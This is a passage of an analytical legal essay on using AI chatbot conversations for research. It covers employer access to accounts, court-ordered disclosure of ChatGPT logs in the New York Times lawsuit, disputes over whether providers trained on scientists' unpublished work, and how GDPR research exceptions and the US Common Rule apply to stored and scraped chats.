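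Control of a transcript can also pass to an employer after the conversation has taken place. If someone opens a personal ChatGPT account with a work email address, OpenAI may move the account into the employer's workspace after giving notice, and the administrator can then read its contents. Anthropic has a similar rule and may skip the notice if the employer has already warned staff that it can monitor such accounts. An employee who asked Claude about a divorce on an account opened with a work address may have given the employer access to that conversation.

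A university can be both the customer and the researcher. Its administrators may be able to retrieve students' chats from a workspace it pays for, and its staff may want to study those chats. The university's contract with the provider allows the retrieval, but the students are not parties to that contract, so it does not establish their consent to be studied.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

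The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they wanted users' chats as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces those articles. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million conversations. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI offered a de-identified sample of 20 million, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

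OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its *Memorandum of law* (2025), the company called the order one of the largest transfers of private information that a US federal court had ever approved. It argued that, by the plaintiffs' own account, at most 0.006% of the 20 million conversations (1,200) could support their allegation.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them adequately: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI stores, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a court order restricted what the parties could do with it. Chats that copied nothing were also relevant, because they could support OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, and Stein answered that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications"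 to the company (order quoted in National Law Review).

That distinguishes a chat from a wiretap, but it does not show that users agreed to let lawyers' experts read their conversations. The court did not need their agreement, even though users owned their chats under OpenAI's terms. An American court can order a party to a lawsuit to produce relevant records that it holds, and OpenAI held these.

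OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company has complied, under controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant chats. It adds that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in its own lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million output logs. The plaintiffs have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

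OpenAI reported in a brief of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates. PayAuthors summarises the brief in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that both sides have asked Stein to decide the case without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. He had not yet ruled on fair use at that point.

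A university could not get chats this way, since it has no lawsuit and the court's restrictions keep the sample within the case. But a provider cannot honestly promise users that only its own researchers will ever see their conversations, because a court can order it to give them to someone else.

### The mathematicians' Codex sessions

A dispute in September 2026 was about ideas rather than private facts. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year studying whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They published their results on 7 September. The next day, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a more famous question of the same kind that carries a million-dollar prize.

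Buckmaster had been putting all the pair's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement in which he says he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. He does not know whether it did and accuses nobody.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that they accessed "no specific user data". But OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system. This denial covers the pair's main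 breakthrough, which came in mid-August, but not their drafts from earlier in the year. OpenAI also points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. Nobody has produced evidence that the pair's sessions contributed to the result.

Owning the chats would have done the mathematicians little good, because copyright covers the wording of a draft but leaves the method of proof free for anyone to use. De-identification would not have helped either, because it removes the author's name but leaves the proof intact. They would have needed a promise to keep their ideas confidential, which OpenAI's consumer terms do not include.

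Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist and doctoral student in Copenhagen, raised a similar concern about Anthropic later that month. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026) reports that after Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, Mestre replied that he and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude. He had no proof that Anthropic had used it. The company answered that it had not known of the earlier work and had not trained Claude on user conversations, although its consumer terms allow such training unless a user opts out.

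Some scientists now withhold material from AI tools. Sandra Laurentino, a biologist in Münster, uses AI only to check code, and she replaces her variable names with generic labels first. Research funders, including Britain's Wellcome Trust, forbid reviewers to upload confidential grant applications, which contain other people's ideas. Researchers who study how scientists use chatbots will therefore find very little text from the scientists most worried about losing their ideas.

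### What a provider can license to a researcher

A provider can give a university access to its chats for research and waive its own objections. The provider may also have rights in the archive as a whole. EU law protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble, but the Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent on creating the data does not count, so it is doubtful whether a chat archive qualifies. The provider can also attach conditions to access, such as barring researchers from trying to identify anyone or publishing whole conversations. These conditions may protect users better than the ownership clause.

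Researchers mostly need no copyright licence to use purely machine-made replies, but they do need one for the user's prompts unless an exception applies. A provider can pass on only the rights the user gave it, and in American law, someone with a non-exclusive licence generally cannot sublicense it without the copyright owner's permission. OpenAI's terms let the company use chats to develop and improve its services but do not mention sublicensing. Google's terms allow sublicensing to other users and contractors, but an independent university is neither. A study that a provider commissions to improve its product fits these terms fairly well. A university running an independent study of loneliness would be safer relying on fair use or the European text and data mining exception than on the provider's licence.

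The provider cannot license pasted text such as the sister's messages, because the woman who pasted them had no right to license them to the provider. A copyright licence, however broad, also cannot supply anyone's consent to research or a legal basis under the GDPR. If the university publishes the messages and the sister objects, the university may have a claim against the provider for promising rights the provider did not have, but this would not protect the university from a claim by the sister.

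## Research rules in European data protection law

A university with a licence to copy a chat still needs a lawful reason to process the personal data in it. In Europe that reason must come from the GDPR, which also applies to companies elsewhere if they offer services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour, so it covers a Californian provider's chats with European users. The GDPR contains several exceptions for scientific research, most of which don't require the person's consent.

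The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, explains these exceptions at length in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the authorities are likely to apply the law. The EDPB (2026) announced the draft on 16 April and took comments until 25 June, so a final version may differ. One respondent, Privacy Next, asked the board to withdraw the draft because the EU's legislators were still debating what should count as scientific research.

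### Whether pseudonymised chats are personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, so a researcher who receives chats labelled with code numbers may hope to be exempt from it. On 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, the firm that had valued the bank. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Several people complained that nobody had told them their comments might go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute went to court.

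The Court of Justice held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who has them. If a recipient has no means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify people, the same file can be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, because the SRB knew who they were when it collected the comments. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

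The ruling helps researchers less with chats than it might with a table of numbers, because people can often be recognised from what they wrote. The university can promise in a contract not to identify anyone, but the EDPB treats such promises as an addition to technical protection. A file can also become personal data again if the university passes it to someone who can recognise the people in it. Anyone who receives whole conversations should therefore assume that the GDPR applies. Counts of how many people asked about each topic are much more likely to fall outside it.

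### What counts as scientific research

The GDPR does not define "scientific research", but its preamble says the term should be read broadly to include applied and privately funded work. The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding what qualifies. The last column of the table applies them to a provider that studies its own users' chats.

| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | How a provider's study could fall short |
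|---|---|---|
| Method | A hypothesis or stated objective, and a systematic plan | Staff browse chats for anything interesting |
| Ethics | The ethical standards of the field, including respect for autonomy and consent to take part | Nobody considers what users would accept |
| Verifiability | Methods and results that others can criticise, normally through publication | The results stay inside the company |
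| Independence | Qualified researchers who choose their questions and methods and are free to publish | Management can stop an awkward paper |
| Aim | Adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if the company also hopes to profit | The only aim is to keep subscribers |
| Contribution | The potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways | The findings concern one button in one app |

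A study that meets all six can be presumed to be scientific research. If it misses some, the controller has to show why it should still count as research.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of an AI start-up that works with a university to study bias in generative models. An ethics board reviews the project, and the team publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer whose marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan advertising does not qualify, because the staff share nothing and are guided only by the company's commercial interests.

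Provider studies can resemble either example, and the same archive can support both kinds. Independence is probably the hardest condition for a provider to meet. Its staff may have doctorates and publish regularly, but an employer usually has some say over what they release. The EDPB accepts limits on sharing that protect trade secrets, so a company need not publish the chats, but it does need to let others assess how it reached its conclusions. Under the EDPB's approach, a provider would not qualify for the exceptions just by using the word "research" in its privacy policy.

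Research archives can qualify too, and so can preparatory work such as sorting, labelling and pseudonymising data. In another of the EDPB's examples, a public agency lets approved researchers study pupils' grades and teachers' notes on pupils' wellbeing through a secure system. The researchers can download only aggregate results. An archive that anyone can download for any purpose is harder to fit into this category.

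### Using chats for a new purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. A company that wants to use existing data for a new purpose normally has to assess how far that purpose departs from the original one. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller adopts suitable safeguards. The EDPB also applies this presumption when one controller passes data to another, so neither a provider nor the university that receives its chats for research has to carry out the assessment.

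The presumption does not work in reverse, so if a university collects chats for a study and a company later wants to use them for advertising, the ordinary assessment applies.

Article 5 also lets a controller keep data for research after the original purpose has ended. To keep chats on this basis, a provider would have to name an area of research, have a reasonable idea of the projects it expects, decide which data those projects need, and regularly review whether it still needs the chats. A general reference to "science" would not be enough to keep every chat indefinitely.

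A compatible purpose does not by itself make the research lawful, but under Recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble, compatible uses require "no separate legal basis from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this would let a provider that had lawfully stored a chat release it for any genuine research project without further justification.

The EDPB reads the recital more narrowly. In its view, a controller may be able to reuse its original legal basis, but must check that the basis also suits the research. Public interest or legitimate interest often will, but consent often won't, because people consent to particular purposes. The recital's wording favours the literal reading, but the EDPB's reading seems better, because recitals only help to interpret the articles and Article 6 requires a legal basis for all processing. It is also safer for researchers to follow, since the authorities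 who share it can fine them.

### Choosing a legal basis

Three of the GDPR's six legal bases matter most for research on chats.

| | Consent | Public interest | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | The person's free, specific and informed agreement | A task laid down in EU or national law | An interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override |
| Typical user | A study that recruits volunteers | A public university | A company or private institute |
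| How someone can stop it | Withdraw consent at any time | Object, on grounds relating to their own situation | Object, on grounds relating to their own situation |
| Main difficulty with chats | Covers only the research described | Depends on the country's law | The controller weighs its own interests against the user's |

A provider that relies on consent for research has to ask for it separately from its terms of service and accept a refusal. The EDPB holds that a company must not make a service conditional on consent to research that the service does not need, and a chatbot can answer questions without researchers reading the conversations. Consent is also doubtful where the party asking has power over the person answering, as a school has over its pupils.

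A controller can avoid these problems by relying on public interest, but only if a law gives it a relevant task. The law does not have to describe each project. The EDPB lists Finland's Data Protection Act and Sweden's law on higher education among the possible sources of such a task. Private bodies can also rely on public interest if the law covers them.

Companies and private institutes without such a law usually rely on legitimate interest. They must have a real interest, show that they need the data for it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The EDPB gives scientific research considerable weight in that balance, whether or not it is done for profit. Providers must weigh this against the risks to users and what users could reasonably expect. Users surveyed by Tran and colleagues rated even well-protected sharing below the midpoint for appropriateness,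 so a provider should be slow to assume that users expect it. Safeguards can tip the balance towards research only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

Legitimate interest matters particularly to providers. OpenAI does not need to study loneliness to perform its contract with a European user, so it would need another legal basis for such a study. A footnote in the EDPB's draft cites a numbered example of a controller changing its basis from contract to legitimate interest. But the example with that number is about politicians' social media posts, so the draft contains no worked example of the situation most providers are in.

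### Broad, dynamic and research consent

Researchers often do not know at the start which questions they will use their data to study. The GDPR's preamble therefore allows people to give broad consent to an area of scientific research.

The research area must have limits. The EDPB would accept oncology or criminology, or an expected result such as better genetic treatments, but a consent form that mentions only "scientific research" is too vague. "Research on how people use chatbots for emotional support" would probably be specific enough, but "research to improve AI" probably would not. Before each new project, the controller must check that it falls within the area and that participants could reasonably expect it. The controller should also publish details of each project so that people can decide whether to withdraw, and consider measures such as an expiry date or an independent oversight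 body.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of university hospitals asks patients for broad consent covering a list of medical disciplines. The hospitals may add new treatment data for five years and must then ask again. An ethics committee reviews each project, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about the research. If the network adds a discipline to the list, it asks patients whether they agree.

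In another example, closer to the situation of a chatbot provider, a chain of fitness studios asks new members whether it may give pseudonymised data about them to researchers in sports medicine. Members can refuse and still join, and the chain has to renew their consent every three years. An internal committee, advised by academically qualified consultants, approves each project. The chain is responsible for handing over the data, and the researchers for how they use it. A chatbot provider could set up a very similar system, asking users about research when they open an account.

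Dynamic consent can cover a whole project or a single stage of one. It gives people a more precise choice, but they have to keep answering requests. The EDPB thinks it suits long studies in which researchers are in regular contact with participants. A controller can also combine it with broad consent, relying on broad consent for projects within the agreed area and asking again about anything outside it.

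Research consent protects people's dignity and integrity. It comes from research ethics and laws other than the GDPR, and is separate from consent to data processing under the GDPR. A public university can therefore ask for someone's consent to join a study but rely on public interest as the legal basis for processing their data. One form can ask for both research consent and GDPR consent if it clearly separates the two requests, although particularly sensitive projects may need two forms.

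A controller can use consent as a safeguard while relying on another legal basis, but the EDPB says it must then respect what the person agreed to. If a university told participants that they could withdraw their chats, it could hardly refuse a later request to do so on the grounds that its legal basis was public interest.

### Health, religion and other special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. A controller needs this exception as well as a legal basis, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Article 9 also covers information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, so a question about how to fast safely during Ramadan may count as data about the user's religion. Because many people ask chatbots about their health, any large sample of ordinary chats will contain special category data.

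Explicit consent is one exception, and it can be broad or dynamic. But it covers only the person who gives it, so a woman's explicit consent would not let a university process information about her sister's depression.

The second possibility is a research law. The GDPR lets the EU and its member states permit the processing of special category data for research, with safeguards, and several member states have done so. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows it without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the person concerned. Sweden requires ethics approval. The EDPB lists these laws and others from Denmark, Finland, France and Italy, but has not examined them. Member states can also add conditions for health data. A university may therefore be able to study chats about depression without consent, while its partner in another country needs consent for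 the same work.

The third exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice requires a clear, deliberate act by the person that opens their own data to the general public. The EDPB concludes that researchers must check the platform's settings and establish that users chose to publish. A person has not made their illness public if a friend uploads a photograph that reveals it.

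### Safeguards, notice and the right to say no

Article 89 requires every research project to have safeguards, whatever its legal basis. Researchers must use anonymised data if that is enough to answer their question, and pseudonymised data if not. They may use data that directly identify people only when strictly necessary. The EDPB lists many other possible measures, such as secure computers from which nobody can copy the files and penalties for trying to identify people. A project that processes special category data on a large scale also needs a formal risk assessment, which should consider effects on participants' relatives and friends.

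A provider that decides to study chats it already holds must also tell its users beforehand, early enough for them to react. If it already expects to do research, it cannot avoid this duty by deleting their contact details. A university that receives chats from a provider has its own duty to inform the users, although the provider can deliver the message.

A controller that did not collect data directly from the people concerned may not have to inform each of them if it cannot find them, or if the effort would be disproportionate because there are very many of them or the data are more than ten years old. The same applies if informing them would make the research impossible. The EDPB's example is a study of reports about suspected child abuse, where the alleged abusers would predictably object. The controller should still normally publish information about the project. These exceptions also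 matter for people mentioned in a chat, whom a researcher usually cannot contact.

Users keep the right to ask for erasure, but a controller can refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB expects erasure to rarely have this effect in large datasets. Removing one chat from a million will hardly change a result, but removing one of the 36 complete histories that Ammari and colleagues studied might.

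People can also object when the controller relies on public or legitimate interest. Their grounds must relate to their own situation, and the EDPB gives the example of someone whose rare disease makes them recognisable in pseudonymised data. The controller can refuse if it strictly needs that person's data for research in the public interest. If the controller relies on consent, the person can withdraw it. Work done before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the controller must stop using the data and, unless it has another legal basis, delete or anonymise them.

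### A provider gives a university pseudonymised chats

Suppose a provider offers a sociology department 100,000 European chats about loneliness, with account names replaced by codes. The department has a research plan and ethics approval, and is free to publish whatever it finds. This is scientific research, so the presumption of compatibility covers both the handover and the study.

The provider and the university each need a legal basis, and each seems to have one. The provider would probably rely on legitimate interests, and a public university on its legal task of doing research.

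Article 9 is the more serious obstacle. Chats about loneliness will contain information about users' health and sex lives, and these users never explicitly consented to the study. The provider needs an exception to release such data and the university needs one to analyse them, so each would have to find a research law that covers its part. Without one, the provider would have to ask its users for explicit consent or give the university anonymised data.

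The university might argue, citing *EDPS v SRB*, that the chats are not personal data in its hands because it cannot identify anyone. This argument is weak for long personal conversations, and even if it succeeded, it would help only the university. The provider knows who its users are, so it would still need a legal basis and an exception under Article 9, and would still have to tell users where their chats were going. It can normally email them, so it would be hard to claim that informing them would take disproportionate effort. In a comparable example from the EDPB, clinics give a university pseudonymised data about patients with post-covid symptoms. The clinics hold the contact details, so they send patients the university's privacy information along with their own.

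The department could also leave the chats with the provider. It would write the research questions and decide which data it needed, and the provider would run the analysis on its own servers and return the totals. The EDPB gives an example in which a business school does this with a loyalty card company. The school is the controller even though it never sees individual purchases, and the company works on its behalf. This arrangement greatly reduces the number of people who can read the chats, but it does not remove the need for a legal basis or an exception under Article 9.

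### A university reuses donated chats

Suppose 200 students gave a university exported copies of their chat histories for a study of how they use AI in coursework. The university relied on their explicit consent. A year later, a colleague wants to use the same histories to study loneliness.

The GDPR presumes that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, but students who agreed to a study of coursework did not consent to a study of loneliness. If they originally gave broad consent to "research on how students use AI", that wording might cover the new project. The university would still have to ask whether the students could reasonably have expected it, and someone who donated their chat histories for a study of essay writing might well be surprised.

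The simplest solution is to ask the students for consent again. The university could instead rely on public interest for the new project, since the EDPB allows a controller to use another legal basis when a new use goes beyond the original consent. It would have to tell the students about the change, and it would need a national research law to cover the special category data, because their explicit consent does not extend to the new study either. This route is more defensible if the students cannot be reached than if the university avoids asking them because it expects some to refuse.

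### A researcher scrapes share links

In the third case, a researcher collects ChatGPT conversations from share links that appear in search results. Research is the original purpose of the collection, so the researcher doesn't need the presumption about later uses. If the researcher works for a university, the university is normally the controller. A researcher working independently is personally responsible for complying with the GDPR.

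Legitimate interest may provide a legal basis for research on conversations. The EDPB gives the example of a private institute that relies on it to collect public social media posts for a study of a dialect, after analysing the risks and adopting safeguards. But chats about an illness are more sensitive, and researchers also need an exception under Article 9 to use them.

A share link rarely shows that the user "manifestly" made a chat public. Creating a link is a deliberate act, but the user may only have wanted to show the chat to one friend. A link that the user posted on an open forum is better evidence. Even then, the exception covers only the user's own information, not that of a sister whose messages appear in the chat.

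The researcher could try to remove every chat that contains health data. But software or a person has to process the chats to find those, so the filtering needs an exception too, which a national research law might provide. In the EDPB's example of a study of young adults' wellbeing, which uses public social media profiles, the researchers notify people through the platform and let them object. A researcher using scraped chats may have no such way to reach users. The researcher might then be excused from contacting them individually, but should at least publish a notice that users could find.

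This project is the hardest of the three to justify because the researcher has neither the users' agreement nor a provider that can contact them. Anyone can open the pages, but that does very little to settle whether the research is allowed.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change several of these rules. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify digital laws. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the proposal would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR and confirm that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected.

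Under the Commission's definition, quoted in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's "general knowledge and wellbeing", and follow the ethical standards of its field. These conditions correspond to three of the EDPB's six factors. Research could include technological development and serve a commercial interest. The definition does not require a systematic method, verifiable results or independence, so an unpublished study by a provider's own staff could meet it more easily than the EDPB's factors.

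The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not automatically be personal for everyone because someone could identify the person. This would have given recipients of pseudonymised chats a stronger argument that the GDPR does not apply to them. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the two bodies also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

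The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament have to agree on the final text. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the present definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In an earlier draft, the Council called for guidelines on when pseudonymised data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities". That would leave regulators to decide much of what *EDPS v SRB* means in practice.

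The Council seems to have changed its position on the definition of research. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the Commission's change. But in November, Science Europe praised the "progress" in the Council's final mandate in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* and proposed further amendments to the definition, which suggests that the Council had restored one. Science Europe wants the law to define research by its nature and methods instead of its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to include basic and exploratory work and attempts to reproduce earlier results.

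Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had no position by 25 October. Negotiations cannot begin without one. Parliament's two lead members left the Commission's definition of research largely intact in a joint draft of June 2026, then proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's definition of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous research in the public interest and drops the sentence on commercial interests. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* counts 22 amendments on the subject, four of which would delete the definition. Several others would state that developing and testing AI systems can be research, while members on the far left and far right want to exclude such work.

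The critics disagree about what is wrong. Wyber reports that more than 130 civil society groups and unions called the proposal the largest rollback of digital rights the EU has attempted. The privacy group noyb accused the Council of creating "massive loopholes for AI" at Europeans' expense. Research organisations mostly want a definition but dispute its terms. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE, 2026) supports simpler rules but fears that parts of the proposal will reduce access to data. Wyber, who writes from the point of view of researchers and libraries, argues that without a definition regulators and courts would keep drawing the boundary case by case.

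The commercial clause may matter most for research on chats. A provider that analyses its own users' conversations would benefit from the Commission's wording but could lose the research exceptions under Kaljurand's wording.

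## When an ethics committee must approve the research

A study that complies with data protection law may still need an ethics committee's approval before it starts. In the United States, most of the rules on approval come from the Common Rule, a set of regulations on research with human subjects that about twenty federal departments and agencies follow. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), on the government's eCFR website, contains the current text. The rule was written mainly with medical research in mind, and a study of stored chats can fall outside it for several reasons.

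In guidance from 2018, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tells institutions to ask, in this order, whether an activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. Researchers need a committee's full review, and either consent or a waiver of it, only if the study is research that involves human subjects and is not exempt.

### Research on a human subject

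Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A sociologist who analyses 100,000 chats to learn who confides in chatbots is doing research, but an engineer who reads chats to find out why the app keeps crashing is not. Journalism and biography about particular people don't count as research, so a reporter can write about one man's ChatGPT history without seeking a committee's approval.

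A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or intervening in their life, as in an interview or an experiment. They are also a human subject if the researcher obtains or uses "identifiable private information" about them. Research on stored chats involves no contact with users, so only the second condition could make them human subjects.

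This definition doesn't require the person to have typed anything. SACHRP, a committee that advised the US health secretary, concluded in *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people should count as human subjects if AI research uses identifiable private information about them. The woman's sister can therefore be a human subject in a study of a chatbot she has never used.

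### Private and identifiable information

Information is private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public. The rule's example is a medical record. Most chats easily meet this test.

Identifiability is harder to determine. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can "readily" find out. This test is narrower than the European one because it depends on what that researcher can do without much trouble.

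Under the HHS guidance, coded data involve no human subjects if the researchers cannot readily work out who the people are, so a university can take pseudonymised chats without any review. One way to meet this condition is an agreement that bars the provider from ever releasing the key to the codes while those people are alive. No ethics committee has to approve the agreement.

HHS does not treat a company that only supplies coded data as taking part in the research, but if its staff also help to analyse the chats or write the paper, that work counts as human subjects research. A joint project with a provider is therefore more likely to need review than one in which the provider only supplies data. If a researcher recognises someone while reading the chats, the project involves human subjects from then on and needs either an exemption or a committee's review. HHS recommends that institutions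 not let researchers decide for themselves that their project involves no human subjects.

### The exemption for secondary research

Even a study of identifiable private information can be exempt. Section 46.104(d)(4) gives four grounds for exempting secondary research, two of which matter for chats:

- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it in a way that does not readily reveal anyone's identity, does not contact the people concerned and will not try to re-identify them.

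The second ground covers researchers who see names but don't record them. A researcher could read conversations on a provider's server with users' names attached, record only the topic and length of each, and not need anyone's consent. The exemption also applies to data about children.

The rule does not define "publicly available". A ChatGPT share link that turns up in a search engine seems to qualify, because the American exemption, unlike European law, does not depend on whether the person chose to publish. SACHRP called the exemption "particularly problematic" for social media posts, and it is even more problematic for a chat whose author never knew it was public.

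Some researchers set themselves a stricter limit. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers 2.1 million greetings, the opening lines that users write for the characters they create. Greetings are much more clearly public than private chats because users write them for strangers to read. Lee and Joseph still treated characters with fewer than 50,000 interactions as semi-private and did not quote from them.

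### Waivers and broad consent

If no exemption applies, the researchers need consent unless the ethics committee waives it. Section 46.116(f) allows a waiver only if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- it could not practicably be done without the waiver
- it could not practicably be done with data that do not identify people
- the waiver will not harm anyone's rights or welfare
- participants receive further information afterwards, where appropriate

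Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. SACHRP expected most AI research that reached a committee to meet this condition, because data collection has become part of everyday life, and thought a waiver very likely. This reasoning is weak for chats because, although companies record people all the time, having a stranger recognise you in a conversation about your marriage is not an everyday harm. The third condition should also stop many projects, since few studies of loneliness need anybody's name.

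A committee is also not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. It would therefore probably disregard the risk that research on companion apps will add to prejudice against their users, although SACHRP considers harms to groups the most important harms in AI research.

Researchers can instead ask for broad consent under section 46.116(d). They must describe the kinds of research they have in mind, what data they might use, who might receive it and for how long. They must also warn participants that they may never hear about individual studies, including some they would have refused. The period can be indefinite, whereas the European examples of broad consent expire after a few years. For each new study, a committee checks the privacy safeguards and whether the study fits what participants agreed to.

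If a user refuses broad consent, no committee may later waive consent for research on that user's identifiable chats. A waiver remains possible if nobody asks, which gives institutions a reason not to ask. Even users who refuse aren't clearly protected, because the rule bans only waivers. A researcher could still remove the names and rely on one of the routes that need no consent.

### The sisters' chat, with and without names

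Suppose an American university with a federal grant obtains the chat in which the woman pasted her sister's messages about depression. The table compares two versions of the file, one that contains both sisters' names and one where the provider has removed the names and the university has no key to recover them.

| Test | Names included | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes | Yes |
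| Is the information private? | Yes, for both sisters | Yes, for both sisters |
| Is it identifiable? | Yes | No, unless a researcher can readily work out who they are |
| Who is a human subject? | Both sisters | Neither |
| Is the study exempt? | Only if the researchers record nothing that identifies either sister | No exemption needed |
| Is consent required? | Yes, from both, unless exempt or waived | No |

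If the names were included, the university would need the woman's consent and either her sister's consent or a waiver. It would struggle to get the waiver because it could study the conversation without knowing who the sisters are. The committee would probably tell the researchers to remove the names.

Once the names are removed, neither sister is a human subject and the Common Rule stops applying, unless someone could still readily recognise them from details such as a job, a town or a hospital stay. The messages about depression are otherwise unchanged. Whoever makes this judgement for the university ought to read some of the chats, because such details can remain even when the column of names is empty.

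### Why free text defeats the test

In 2022, SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data. It stated that removing identifiers no longer prevents identification. The federal agencies had committed in the rule to re-examine what "identifiable" means within a year and then at least every four years, and SACHRP urged the health secretary to follow through.

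Identifying details are hardest to remove from free text. A researcher can replace an exact age in a table with an age band and lose little information. But the identifying details in a chat, such as the user's illness, employer or quarrel with a landlord, are often what the researcher wants to study, and removing them can leave little of the conversation.

The word "readily" also makes the test unstable, because how readily someone can be identified depends on the tools available. Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, with up to 85% of first guesses correct. Such guesses don't name anyone, but they narrow the search considerably, and models have improved a lot since then. A file that a committee rightly considered safe in 2022 may be identifiable now.

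Alzughbi and colleagues had 157 people each rate 12 descriptions of chatbot studies, and found that anonymisation and explicit consent both made people more willing to take part. They also warn that anonymisation is "difficult to guarantee for conversational data". Researchers who recruit people by promising anonymisation may therefore be unable to keep that promise.

Research ethics professionals have also begun to ask whether institutions can still meet the rule's commitments on privacy. PRIM&R's *The Assurance of Privacy and Confidentiality in Research* (2026), a workshop held in March 2026, examined this question. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, reports that federal staff have suggested they may need new criteria for judging confidentiality.

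HHS, by contrast, says in its regulatory plan that it is considering more exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities", but it has not published their wording. LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026) dates the plan to 3 July. *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* (בליזובסקי, 2026) reports that the department acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. There is a fair case for exempting harmless projects, and a study that only counts topics may well be one. But deleting the names from a collection of full conversations is not enough to make it low-risk.

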